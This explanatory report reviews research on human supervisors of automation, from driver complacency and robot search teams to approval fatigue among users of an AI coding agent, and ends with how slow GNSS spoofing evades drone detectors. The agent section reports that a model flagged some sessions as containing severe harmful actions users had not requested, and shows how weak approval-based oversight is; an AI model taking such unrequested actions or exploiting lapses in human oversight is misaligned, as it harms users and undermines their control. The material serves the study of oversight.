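The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, found a similar change in drivers using partial automation, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), researcher Ian Reagan says the study shows some drivers may become "lulled into a false sense of security over time". Attention alerts did not fully solve the problem. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports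 that some people learned to stop the alerts with quick movements and then return to their distractions.

However, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe the earlier research as mixed. Some studies, but not all, found many more glances away from the road when the automation was on.

It also makes some sense to check a reliable machine less. A supervisor with six drones should spend more time on one that fails every week than on one that fails every year. Whether a more reliable machine makes the system safer depends on how fast the share of faults she misses rises as the machine fails less often.

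Suppose a drone develops 100 dangerous faults in 10,000 flights and its supervisor misses 10 percent of them, so ten go uncorrected. New software cuts the faults to ten, but the supervisor now checks less and misses half, so five go uncorrected. The system is safer, but a designer who assumed she would still miss 10 percent would have expected only one uncorrected fault. If the software had cut the faults only to 50 and her miss rate had risen to 30 percent, 15 would go uncorrected, and the system would be less safe than before even though the drone developed fewer faults.

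People can also rely too much on a machine while they are actively working with it. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey and others in which an automated aid helped people diagnose faults but was occasionally wrong. The aid improved their performance on diagnosis and on a second task, but about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Looking at the display more often would not necessarily have helped them, because they needed to question the aid's diagnosis.

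### The out-of-the-loop problem

A supervisor who notices a failure may still struggle to take over, because she has not been following the reasons for the machine's decisions. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with a navigation task. People chose a route with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem. The researchers varied how much control people had over the decision, then made the expert system fail.

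Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people lost less awareness when they had more control. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell because people went from actively working through information to passively receiving it. A passive supervisor may see every number on her display, but when the machine stops she has to work out what they mean, which lengthens the *t*(understand) stage.

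Skills also decline without practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation", because the machine takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled and leaves them the unusual cases that need the most skill. In Manzey's experiment, people who had used the highest level of automation did worse when they had to return to manual work, so he and his colleagues recommended medium levels of automation where people need to keep their manual skills.

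Onnasch and Wickens combined data from 18 experiments to study how these effects change with the degree of automation. The stages of a task run from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out an action. By their definition, the degree of automation rises when automation takes over later stages or does more of the work within a stage. They examined routine performance, performance after the automation failed, workload and situation awareness.

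With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and, to a lesser extent, had a lower workload. But their awareness was worse, and so was their performance when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. Human-on-the-loop systems choose actions by definition, so they are among the systems where these losses are most likely.

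Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using results like these to predict performance in complex work. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from their parts, so they would rather derive design principles from studies of complex work itself. Their objection is a good reason not to apply a number from a laboratory task to a power plant. It is weaker against the general warning that people may handle failures badly after automation has worked well for a long time, because experiments with real vehicles have found this too.

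### The Volvo test-track experiments

Researchers at Volvo Cars and Chalmers University asked 76 drivers to supervise an automated Volvo XC90 on a test track. The car followed another vehicle for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. The vehicle in front then swerved to reveal either a garbage bag or a stationary inflatable car. The automated car did not brake or give a warning, and 21 drivers (28 percent) hit the object.

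Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video to reconstruct the drivers' reactions. The object first became visible as the automated car came over a crest, about 11 seconds before reaching it. About three seconds later, the vehicle in front hid it again. That vehicle began to swerve when the automated car was 3.5 seconds from the object, and the object was fully visible with 2.5 seconds left.

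After the test, drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. The table gives median times, in seconds before the car reached the object.

| | Low-trust drivers | High-trust drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Showed surprise | 7.34 s | 7.57 s |
| Put hands on the wheel, if they were off it | 2.40 s | 1.23 s |
| Started to steer | 1.91 s | 1.10 s |
| Hit the object | 0 of 26 | 21 of 46 |

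The other four drivers reported medium trust and avoided the object.

Both groups noticed something unusual at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers acted later. The delay therefore came mainly from understanding that they had to act and deciding to do so. They steered about 0.8 seconds later, and a car at 70 km/h travels roughly 16 metres in that time. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed seemed to notice the object later than those who did not, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

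Nearly all the drivers were looking at the road during the last two seconds. Of the 21 drivers who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. In interviews, 95 percent of them said they had expected the car to act.

Training had not corrected this expectation. Sixty of the 76 drivers had been taught that the car could not detect objects on the road, and 16 of them still crashed. Half of the 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the other 30, and those with their hands on the wheel did not steer any earlier.

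Attention still mattered, as most of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road ahead less than others during the previous half hour. In an earlier experiment, 30 other drivers received no attention reminders and the car braked by itself. Eleven of them looked away for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. After the researchers introduced reminders, no driver looked away for that long, but some still did not understand that they had to act.

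An earlier failure did not reliably make drivers more careful. For 16 of the 76 drivers, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the garbage bag. Six of them did not intervene, and five of the 16 later hit the bag.

These results do not show how often such crashes would happen on public roads. The drivers were Volvo employees on a track with no other traffic, they knew they were in a study, and people from the research team were in the car. Some may have guessed that hitting the object would not be dangerous. The drivers also rated their trust after hitting or avoiding the object, which could have influenced their answers. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore claim only that trust was associated with crashing, not that it caused the crashes.

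### Monitoring on the ground and in the air

The time a supervisor needs to understand a hazard may also depend on the space she has to watch. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulated ground vehicle surrounded by eight other vehicles with a simulated drone surrounded by fourteen other drones at three altitudes.

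In each trial, up to three of these vehicles or drones moved towards the one the participant was monitoring. The 18 participants used camera screens, a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each hazard, or both. They then reported the number, positions and order of the hazards, and rated their situation awareness and workload.

With screens alone, the average awareness score was 21.28 on the ground and 15.98 in the air. Participants also rated their workload higher in the air than on the ground, whichever interface they used.

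The awareness score adds people's ratings of how well they understood the situation and how much attention they could give it, then subtracts their ratings of how demanding it was. The score dropped 5.3 points from ground to air. Higher demand ratings lowered it by about 5.6 points and lower understanding ratings by about 2.1, while higher attention ratings raised it by about 2.4. The drop therefore largely reflects participants' feeling that the aerial scene was more demanding, rather than evidence that they knew less about it.

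Both the vest alone and the vest with the screens produced higher awareness scores than the screens alone, and neither significantly changed workload. In the air, both arrangements had an average score of 21.52. But only the vest with the screens significantly improved people's ratings of how well they understood the situation.

Participants' awareness scores went up with the vest alone, which is odd because they could not see the scene at all. They may have felt confident about the little information they had. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which this kind of rating reflected confidence more than accurate knowledge. Their results do not include the accuracy of the hazard reports, which would have helped settle the question.

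The study also did not test vigilance. A tone announced the hazards after about ten seconds, so participants did not have to keep watching for a rare event, and they could take as long as they liked to respond. Compared with the ground scene, the aerial scene had more possible hazard positions as well as more altitudes, and the vest used a more complicated code for it. The results support testing aerial displays separately, but they do not show how much of the difficulty came from altitude.

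### Supervising AI agents

AI agents that write software have created a new kind of supervisor, who reads commands and text instead of watching a camera feed. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally required the user to approve each action by default, which is a human-in-the-loop design. If the user turns on automatic approval but keeps watching and can interrupt, the design becomes human-on-the-loop.

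Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people move from one design to the other. The company analysed millions of interactions with its agents and found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work an agent does between one human input and the next.)

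Anthropic interprets this as a change from reviewing every action to intervening when necessary. The longest turns also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, though the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

The pattern has other possible explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that manual approval was the default setting, so some of the increase may come from users who had learned to set up the product as they preferred. Interruptions may also rise because a user who approves each command can refuse a bad one, while a user who has turned on automatic approval can object only by interrupting the agent.

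More approval requests do not necessarily lead to more careful checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company later measured this by inserting a dangerous command for which it knew the correct response.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each saw a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run, and the testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6 percent) rejected the command.

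Testers also did worse later in a session, rejecting about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that repeated approvals reduce vigilance. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous commands, so the people who reached 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start.

In this test, habitual human checking added very little to an automatic classifier. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the human testers caught only six that it missed. If both had checked every command and either could have blocked it, together they would have stopped 943, raising the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

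Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a dangerous command did not threaten their own files, and professional developers might be more careful with a live system. The result is still a strong reason not to count an approval button as effective oversight.

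### What the logs leave out

Records of ordinary use show how often and when people approve, refuse and interrupt, but not whether they read a command before approving it or whether they missed a problem.

To measure how well users catch an agent's mistakes, a researcher needs to know which turns contained mistakes as well as which ones users interrupted. Suppose two users each interrupt an agent in nine turns out of 100, and the agent makes a serious mistake in nine of each user's turns. If the first user stops all nine mistakes and the second interrupts only harmless turns, they have the same interruption rate, but their hit rates are 100 percent and zero.

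An increase in interruptions doesn't by itself show that users have become better at noticing trouble, because people also interrupt when they change their minds or want to add an instruction. News reports can easily read too much into interruption counts. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says that experienced users interrupt more when something seems unusual, which is plausible, but the counts alone don't establish it.

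The same problem affects measures of how long agents work alone. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a separate study of coding agents by Jellyfish Research, defines a turn as a run of command-line activity between two human inputs and focuses on the longest turns. A user who watches silently for 40 minutes and one who is away for 40 minutes produce turns of the same length, but by the definitions used here, the first user's agent is human-on-the-loop and the second's is fully autonomous.

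Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those using the automatic classifier. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm in ordinary use. Users also chose their own settings, and people doing riskier work may have been more likely to choose manual approval, which could explain some of the difference.

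### When monitors stay effective

People can supervise automation well under some conditions. In the Volvo experiments, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object, including everyone who reported low trust in the car's ability to handle it. But a supervisor needs to know which problems the machine will handle and which she must handle herself, rather than simply distrust it.

A clear request and enough time may help drivers take over even after a long period of automation. In another Swedish test-track experiment, a car signalled its drivers to take over before they reached a road-work zone. Whether they had used the automation for a short or a long time, all of them switched it off well ahead of the zone, and none crashed. They steered at least as early as drivers who had been driving manually. The researchers could not tell how much the realistic setting and the time between the request and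 the hazard each contributed to this success. A machine can make such a request only if it can identify the problem in advance.

Active tasks can keep a supervisor's attention on important decisions. Endsley and Kiris found that people with more control lost less awareness. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with this, since users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3 percent of its requests to take individual actions. A plan lets users consider the purpose of the work before it begins. But some users may have rejected plans because they wanted a different feature, so the higher rejection rate does not prove that they were better at finding dangerous mistakes.

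Keeping the supervisor active also lengthens the interaction time for each machine, so it lowers her fan-out.

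## Measured performance with and without a supervisor

A supervisor who steps in may correct a mistake, but she may also spoil something the machine was doing well. Suppose the machine takes the right action with probability *a*. When it is wrong, she puts it right in a share *c* of cases. When it is right, she replaces its action with a wrong one in a share *s* of cases. The team is then right with probability

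*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Take a supervisor who corrects half of the machine's errors (*c* = 0.5) and spoils one right action in 20 (*s* = 0.05).

| Machine alone | Machine with supervisor | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | +6 |
| 90% | 90.5% | +0.5 |
| 95% | 92.75% | −2.25 |
| 99% | 94.55% | −4.45 |

She is equally skilled in every row. A better machine gives her fewer errors to correct and more right actions to spoil.

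### The break-even point

The supervisor improves on the machine only if the errors she corrects outnumber the right actions she spoils:

(1 − *a*)*c* > *as*, which is the same as *a* < *c*/(*c* + *s*).

A supervisor who corrects half of a machine's errors but spoils 5 percent of its right actions improves performance only if the machine alone is right less than about 91 percent of the time (0.5/0.55). If the machine is right 99 percent of the time and she still corrects half of its errors, she would have to spoil fewer than about one right action in 200 to help.

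The calculation assumes that every action is either right or wrong and that *c* and *s* stay the same as the machine improves. In practice *c* may well fall, because people check a reliable machine less. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor doesn't slow the machine down and that all mistakes are equally serious.

The last assumption often fails. Let *L* be the cost of a machine error that nobody corrects and *K* the cost of a right action that she spoils. She is then worth having if

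(1 − *a*)*cL* > *asK*.

Suppose an uncorrected error wrecks a drone and costs 10 units, while a spoiled action makes the drone hover for a minute and costs 1 unit. If the machine is right 95 percent of the time, a supervisor who corrects half of its errors and spoils 5 percent of its correct actions saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 units per action and wastes 0.95 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.0475 units. She saves money overall even though she makes the team less accurate.

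The experiments below mostly report the final score, which shows the net effect of a supervisor without separating the corrections from the damage.

### Real robots in Brisbane

The most direct comparison, *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022), used real robots on a real site. It analysed 16 search missions modelled on the Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which teams sent robots underground to find hidden objects. Four were hour-long cave runs from the researchers' own records, all with an operator. In those runs, the operators drove the robots by hand only 3.6 percent of the time, which made the researchers wonder how much the robots needed them.

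The other 12 missions formed a controlled experiment at a test site in Brisbane. Two expert operators, who had each done about 100 earlier runs, directed three or four ground robots for 30 minutes. Each operator then watched the robots search the same course autonomously. Each of the three courses had 16 objects, including ropes, helmets and a mannequin that stood in for a survivor.

People were still involved in the autonomous runs. The robots' detectors produced so many false alarms that the operator had to confirm each find before it counted, and safety observers followed the robots with an emergency stop. The experiment therefore measured what an operator adds by steering the robots, not how the robots perform without any human involvement.

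| Course and operator | Objects found with operator control | Objects found by autonomous robots |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

These counts come from the mission-by-mission records. In their text, Robinson and colleagues report an autonomous total of 81, which seems to include two objects the operator confirmed after the 30 minutes were up.

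Operator control never lowered the number of objects found, but one pair of missions accounted for seven of the 11 extra finds. Excluding that pair, the scores were 76 out of 80 with operator control and 72 without it. In the pair's autonomous run, the robots had trouble with a narrow gap. One got through but then stopped exploring because the software generated no new task on the far side. The operator said afterwards that a couple of waypoints would probably have been enough to restart it. But in another autonomous run on the same course, the robots found 14 objects in time.

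The operator's value came largely from one rare failure, and six pairs of missions are too few to show how often such failures happen. Each pair also began with the operator-controlled run, so wear on the robots or familiarity with the course could have affected the second run.

### Which interventions helped

Operators spent about 70 percent of mission time in a mode where the robots navigated by themselves but followed the operator's priorities. They drove a robot by hand for about two minutes per mission. The interventions they found useful were mostly small, such as a waypoint beyond a tight corner, a priority area that the robots would otherwise have left until last, or a quick push away from an obstacle. The operator-controlled teams covered about 11 percent more ground and made their first find 38 seconds sooner on average.

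Operators were slower to deal with what the robots found when steering the robots themselves. On average, they first looked at a detection after 103 seconds, compared with 68 seconds in the autonomous runs, and took another 101 seconds to submit the find, compared with 31. An operator steering one robot can't check another's pictures. Nobody had told the operators to minimise this delay, but in a real rescue an extra 105 seconds could matter to an injured person.

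In the last pair of missions, both teams found all 16 objects, and the autonomous team finished about four minutes sooner. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which he and a colleague took over because they did not trust the software, then rolled the robots over and damaged them. Another said he had intervened more on a day when he was in a bad mood, which suggests that *s* can change from day to day.

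The operators rated the missions they controlled as more demanding. Safety differed little between the two designs, with two incidents under operator control and three without. After watching the autonomous runs, both operators said they trusted the robots more, and one concluded that he should leave them alone unless he had a clear reason to step in. Letting supervisors watch the machine work unaided may therefore be an easy way to reduce *s*.

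### Novices and experts

Experts know which difficulties a robot usually overcomes. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues recruited 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and five experienced operators to find out what happens when a supervisor lacks this knowledge (*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 2026).

All 27 participants watched the same recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. In each tunnel, they could intervene once by placing waypoints for the robot to follow. The recording stopped when they intervened, and the researchers ran the simulation forward from that point. They compared how much ground the robot covered with how much an unassisted robot covered.

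Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped near a wall, while more experienced people gave it time to free itself. Experienced operators also pointed the robot away from where it had failed. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow passage that it could not easily handle.

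The robot performed better with an intermediate or experienced supervisor than it did alone. Novices made no significant difference on average, and some reduced the area it covered. These comparisons need some caution, partly because there were only five experienced operators. The overall difference between the groups was also only modestly significant (*p* = 0.036), which is hard to reconcile with the far stronger results (*p* < 0.001) the researchers report for individual pairs of groups.

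Human help generally improved coverage in three of the four tunnels, but in the fourth the robot did better alone. It had no serious trouble there until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this mistake. The rest had presumably used their one intervention earlier, when the robot was doing acceptably.

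The design probably affects the results in both directions. It favors the supervisors because every tunnel contained a planned failure for them to correct. But it also puts them at a disadvantage because, unlike real supervisors, they could not try again after intervening too early.

Supervisors' self-confidence was a poor indicator of their skill, so the robot could not have used it to decide whether to follow their input. On a scale from 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 on average, experienced operators at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2, though only 19 of the 27 people gave complete answers.

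### What a planner cannot see

A supervisor can help most when she knows something the software does not take into account. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011) describes a human-on-the-loop experiment that included such a case. A team of simulated vehicles searched for moving targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The vehicles bid for tasks, and each task went to the highest bidder. The operator guided the search and had to approve any use of weapons.

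The planner divided the map into cells and tracked the probability *p* that each one held an undiscovered target. When a vehicle observed a fraction *f* of a cell, the planner reduced that probability to *p*(1 − *f*). For example, if a cell had a 40 percent chance of hiding a target and a vehicle saw half of the cell, the chance would fall to 20 percent. Each vehicle with time to spare then took the path with the highest total probability.

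The planner looked only four waypoints ahead because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. A vehicle planning its own search path therefore could not account for an area ten waypoints away, even if it was the most promising one. The operator could see the whole map and create a search task in that area, and the planner would then choose a vehicle and work out its route.

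Cummings and colleagues report that human guidance improved performance by 50 percent in the best case, but did not significantly improve tasks that depended on fast, precise calculation. This pattern makes sense because the operator helped with the part of the search that the planner's short horizon left out, and could add little where the computer already did well.

### Too many new plans

A planner's speed can become a problem for the supervisor, because a computer can produce new plans much faster than a person can judge them. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) tested three rates at which the automation prompted the operator to consider a new plan for a mixed team of vehicles. Rapid replanning could cause a high workload and eventually worsen the whole system's performance.

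Suppose, for illustration, that an operator takes 15 seconds to review a plan. A prompt every two minutes then uses an eighth of the operator's time, and a prompt every 30 seconds uses half. More frequent prompts leave less time for identifying targets or guiding the search, even if each new plan is slightly better than the last.

*Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) explains that operators in the earlier experiment could ask for a new plan whenever they liked, as well as when prompted. Those who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own raised their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. People with video-game experience tended to work with the automation more and got better results, while people with negative attitudes towards drones tended to do worse.

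These are associations, so they do not prove that following the prompts would have helped the weaker operators. Some may have ignored the prompts because they were already overloaded. Still, more intervention was clearly associated with a worse result in this experiment.

An obvious remedy is to let operators choose the rate, and most did when Clare and colleagues gave them the option. But the initial rate significantly influenced the rates they chose later, so a poor default may still affect the mission after the operator has changed it.

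### When automation raises the score and the damage

More automation does not always improve results either. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) compared mission performance under the four scheduling aids already described for an operator of four attack drones.

The active aid, the second most automated of the four, produced the worst performance, because its users tried to perfect the whole schedule.

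Management by exception performed best on several measures. It also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target.

The reason is probably what happened when the operator was late. During a mission, new intelligence could change which targets the drones should attack. At the lower levels of automation, a drone circled over its target until the operator acted, so an operator who had fallen behind missed the target. Under management by exception, the software checked that the drone was in the right place at the right time, but the operator had to judge whether the target was appropriate. If the operator missed the change or the 30-second warning, the attack went ahead.

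A higher average score can therefore hide an increase in the worst kind of error. In terms of the cost formula, the software avoided many small delays but made some uncorrected errors much more serious. The experiment can't show whether the drones would have done better without an operator, since every version had one.

### Better than the person, worse than the machine

The broadest evidence comes from studies in which an AI system helps a person with a task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

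On average, a person and an AI working together did better than the person alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when the person was better alone (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that produced both outcomes with the same design and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time.

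| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people assisted by the AI scored 69 percent, 14 points higher than people alone and four points lower than the AI alone. A person who followed the AI in a random 78 percent of cases and used her own judgment in the rest would get the same score. A team can do better than the person but worse than the AI because she gains accuracy when she adopts a better answer than her own, but loses some of that gain when she overrules the AI without good reason.

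Neither people nor the AI alone reached 90 percent accuracy with the birds, so a random mixture of their answers could not have either. People must have known, to some extent, when the AI was wrong. By the formula at the start of this section, they must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors, and more if they changed any right answers to wrong ones. With the hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5.5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, even if they corrected none of its errors.

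Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the results but remains a hypothesis. Showing people the AI's explanations and confidence levels, two popular ways to help with that judgment, made no significant difference on average.

The type of task also mattered. The average effect of combining was negative when people had to choose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as text or an image, it was positive (0.19) but not significantly different from zero.

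These experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, and most did not use generative AI. An October 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative systems and combines 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost entirely different studies. People working with AI again did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

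The larger loss does not show that teamwork has deteriorated, because the margins of error overlap and the tasks differ. The researchers also relied on AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage. In the update, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, as the operator and planner did in the search experiment. The researchers caution that other features of those studies might explain this association.

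Both analyses set a demanding standard by comparing the human-machine combination with whichever of the two performs better alone. The better performer is easy to identify after an experiment, but an organisation has to choose in advance. It may also need a person for legal or ethical reasons, and then a combination that outperforms the person alone is still useful.

### From decision aids to supervision

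These results may not fully apply to someone watching six drones. In over 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Cases came to the person one at a time and waited for an answer, which is closer to a human-in-the-loop design. An on-the-loop supervisor has to find problems herself while the machine keeps acting.

Her inattention limits the damage as well as the benefit. If she examines only a share *v* of the machine's actions, chosen at random, she changes the team's accuracy by

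*v*[(1 − *a*)*c* − *as*].

When a supervisor reviews fewer actions, the effect on performance shrinks, but the break-even point between helping and harming stays the same. A supervisor who would lower the machine's performance by judging every action would still lower it, though by less, by judging a tenth of them.

The supervisor from the start of this section can improve overall accuracy if she reviews only the cases the machine is likely to get wrong. Suppose the machine is right 95 percent of the time overall, but only 70 percent of the time in the hardest tenth of cases. If she reviewed only that tenth, she would raise accuracy there from 70 to 81.5 percent, and overall accuracy from 95 to 96.15 percent. When she judged every case, overall accuracy fell to 92.75 percent. A study that gives people every case to decide can therefore underestimate the benefit of a supervisor who knows when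 not to intervene, provided that she or the machine can recognise the hard cases.

A robot's actions also affect one another, unlike judgments about separate hotel reviews. A robot that takes a wrong turn may correct itself a minute later, so a supervisor who correctly spots the mistake can still waste time by intervening. But a wrong waypoint can affect everything the robot does next. Robot mistakes also vary more in severity than mistakes in classifying birds, since a robot can fall into a ditch.

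For many supervised systems, comparison with a person alone hardly makes sense. One person cannot fly six drones by hand, for example. Designers most need to compare the supervised system with the machine alone. The Brisbane experiment did this and found that expert operators improved performance on average. The meta-analyses give good reason not to assume the same gain elsewhere, but a *g* of −0.23 measured with decision aids does not estimate how much a supervisor would reduce a drone system's performance.

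### Should the supervisor always prevail?

If the value of human input varies this much, a machine could weight that input accordingly. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory have proposed an approach they call privileged sensing, which treats the person as a special source of information. The person's input carries more or less weight depending on the context, instead of always prevailing.

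A standard rule for combining independent judgments shows how this could work, though the Army's method may differ. If two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, a source that is right with probability *p* gets the weight ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the system follows the side with more weight. Suppose a drone's heat camera, which is right 90 percent of the time, classifies a warm patch as a chimney. The operator, who is right 75 percent of the time, thinks it is a person. The camera has a weight of 2.2 and the operator 1.1, so the system sides with the camera. On a hot afternoon, sunlit roofs might cut the camera's accuracy to 60 percent. Its weight would then fall to 0.4, and the system would side with the operator.

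A rescue service would probably send the drone for another look in both cases, because leaving someone on a roof is much worse than a short detour. The weights therefore have to reflect how harmful each mistake would be as well as how accurate each source is.

The bird and hotel results support the premise that no single rule for human input will suit every task. So does the tunnel study, where experienced supervisors improved on the robot and novices on average did not. But this evidence is indirect, because neither experiment tested a system that adjusts the weights during a mission. The novices' confidence ratings also show how easily such a system could rely on a misleading signal.

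The strongest reason to keep final authority with a human is that the weights are based on past cases. A supervisor is most valuable when something happens that the designers did not foresee, such as a bridge collapsing that morning, and past accuracy is then a poor guide to who is right. The software can also rate a faulty or compromised sensor as perfectly reliable, and might then overrule the one person able to see the problem.

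It would be hard to hold a commander to account for an attack that the software carried out over her objection, and the Pentagon's directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. A supervisor also needs to know whether her commands will take effect. If their weight in the system's decisions varies and she can't see it, she may waste her last few seconds on a command that does nothing.

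Human input can also be wrong, as it was for the Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus.

A designer can treat different commands differently. For example, a drone could always obey an order to hover, but only weigh the operator's opinion about where to search next. Where stopping does little harm, *K* is small, so a supervisor may be worth having even if they often stop the machine needlessly. Stopping can do more harm in other settings, such as when a stationary robotaxi in San Francisco held up an ambulance crew behind it.

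## The supervisor as an independent check against navigation attacks

Neither a spoofed drone's software nor the operator's map shows anything wrong, but a person looking at the camera picture may see that the drone is somewhere else.

Spoofing is possible because civilian satellite signals carry nothing that proves who sent them. Park and Yoo (2026) explain in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* that an attacker can imitate the satellites and override the real signals using a software-defined radio, a transmitter that a computer can program to produce many kinds of signal. They cite field demonstrations in which researchers captured and controlled a flying aircraft this way. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) reports that spoofing also interfered with a US Customs and Border Protection drone mission near the Mexican border.

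### Why small errors escape detection

A false position reading makes the flight computer steer the drone off course, but most flight computers have some defence against this. They predict the drone's next position from its last estimated position and its motion sensors, then compare the prediction with the satellite reading. Let *d* be the difference between the two and σ the usual size of its random error. A common detector, the χ² (chi-squared) test, raises an alarm when *d*²/σ² exceeds a chosen limit. According to *Towards Resilient UAV* (2019), a high value is significant evidence of an error that may come from an attack, but a low value means only that there is not enough evidence of an error.

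Suppose σ is 2 metres and the limit is 9, so the alarm sounds when the reading is more than 6 metres from the prediction. Random error alone would set it off about once in 370 readings. An attacker who suddenly moves the reported position by 50 metres produces a value of 625, and the alarm sounds at once.

A patient attacker instead moves the false position by 10 centimetres a second. If the computer takes one reading a second and corrects its estimate by a tenth of the difference each time, the estimate follows about one metre behind the false position. This lag adds only 0.25 to the average value of *d*²/σ², so the detector rarely reacts. After ten minutes, the drone is about 60 metres off course.

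*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, by Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, models a stealthy attack on a drone's navigation using a grid. When the drone tries to fly north, the attacker can make it fly north-west, north or north-east, but a sharper turn would reveal the attack. The drone knows only its believed position, while the attacker also knows the true one. After five moves, the believed and true positions can be five squares apart, even though no single move looked suspicious.

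A better detector can catch some of these attacks by adding up small differences over time, since the false readings all pull in the same direction. Park and Yoo tested such a monitor in simulation with drifts of 2 to 20 centimetres a second. It detected the attack in all 20 runs at each speed, while the autopilot's built-in alarm did not go off. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack. Whether an attack is stealthy therefore depends on the detector. But such an alarm does not give the drone's true position.

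Drones can also check one another by comparing their reported positions with the distances they measure between themselves. The survey of traffic management recommends research on such cooperation. The check works when an attacker spoofs one drone, but moving every reported position 60 metres east leaves the distances between them unchanged. One published detector that Park and Yoo reproduced flagged such a shared drift only 1.7 percent of the time, below its 5 percent false-alarm rate.

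### Comparing the picture with the map

Detecting a shared drift requires a reference outside the satellite system. The camera provides one because it shows the drone's true surroundings, whatever position the receiver reports. In a geolocation check, the operator looks at the reported position on the map, works out what the camera should show there, and compares this with the video.

A camera pointing straight down from 100 metres with a 60-degree field of view shows a strip of ground about 115 metres wide. The operator will see nothing wrong if the drone is one metre off course, but if it is 60 metres off, a road junction that should be in the middle of the picture will be just outside it.

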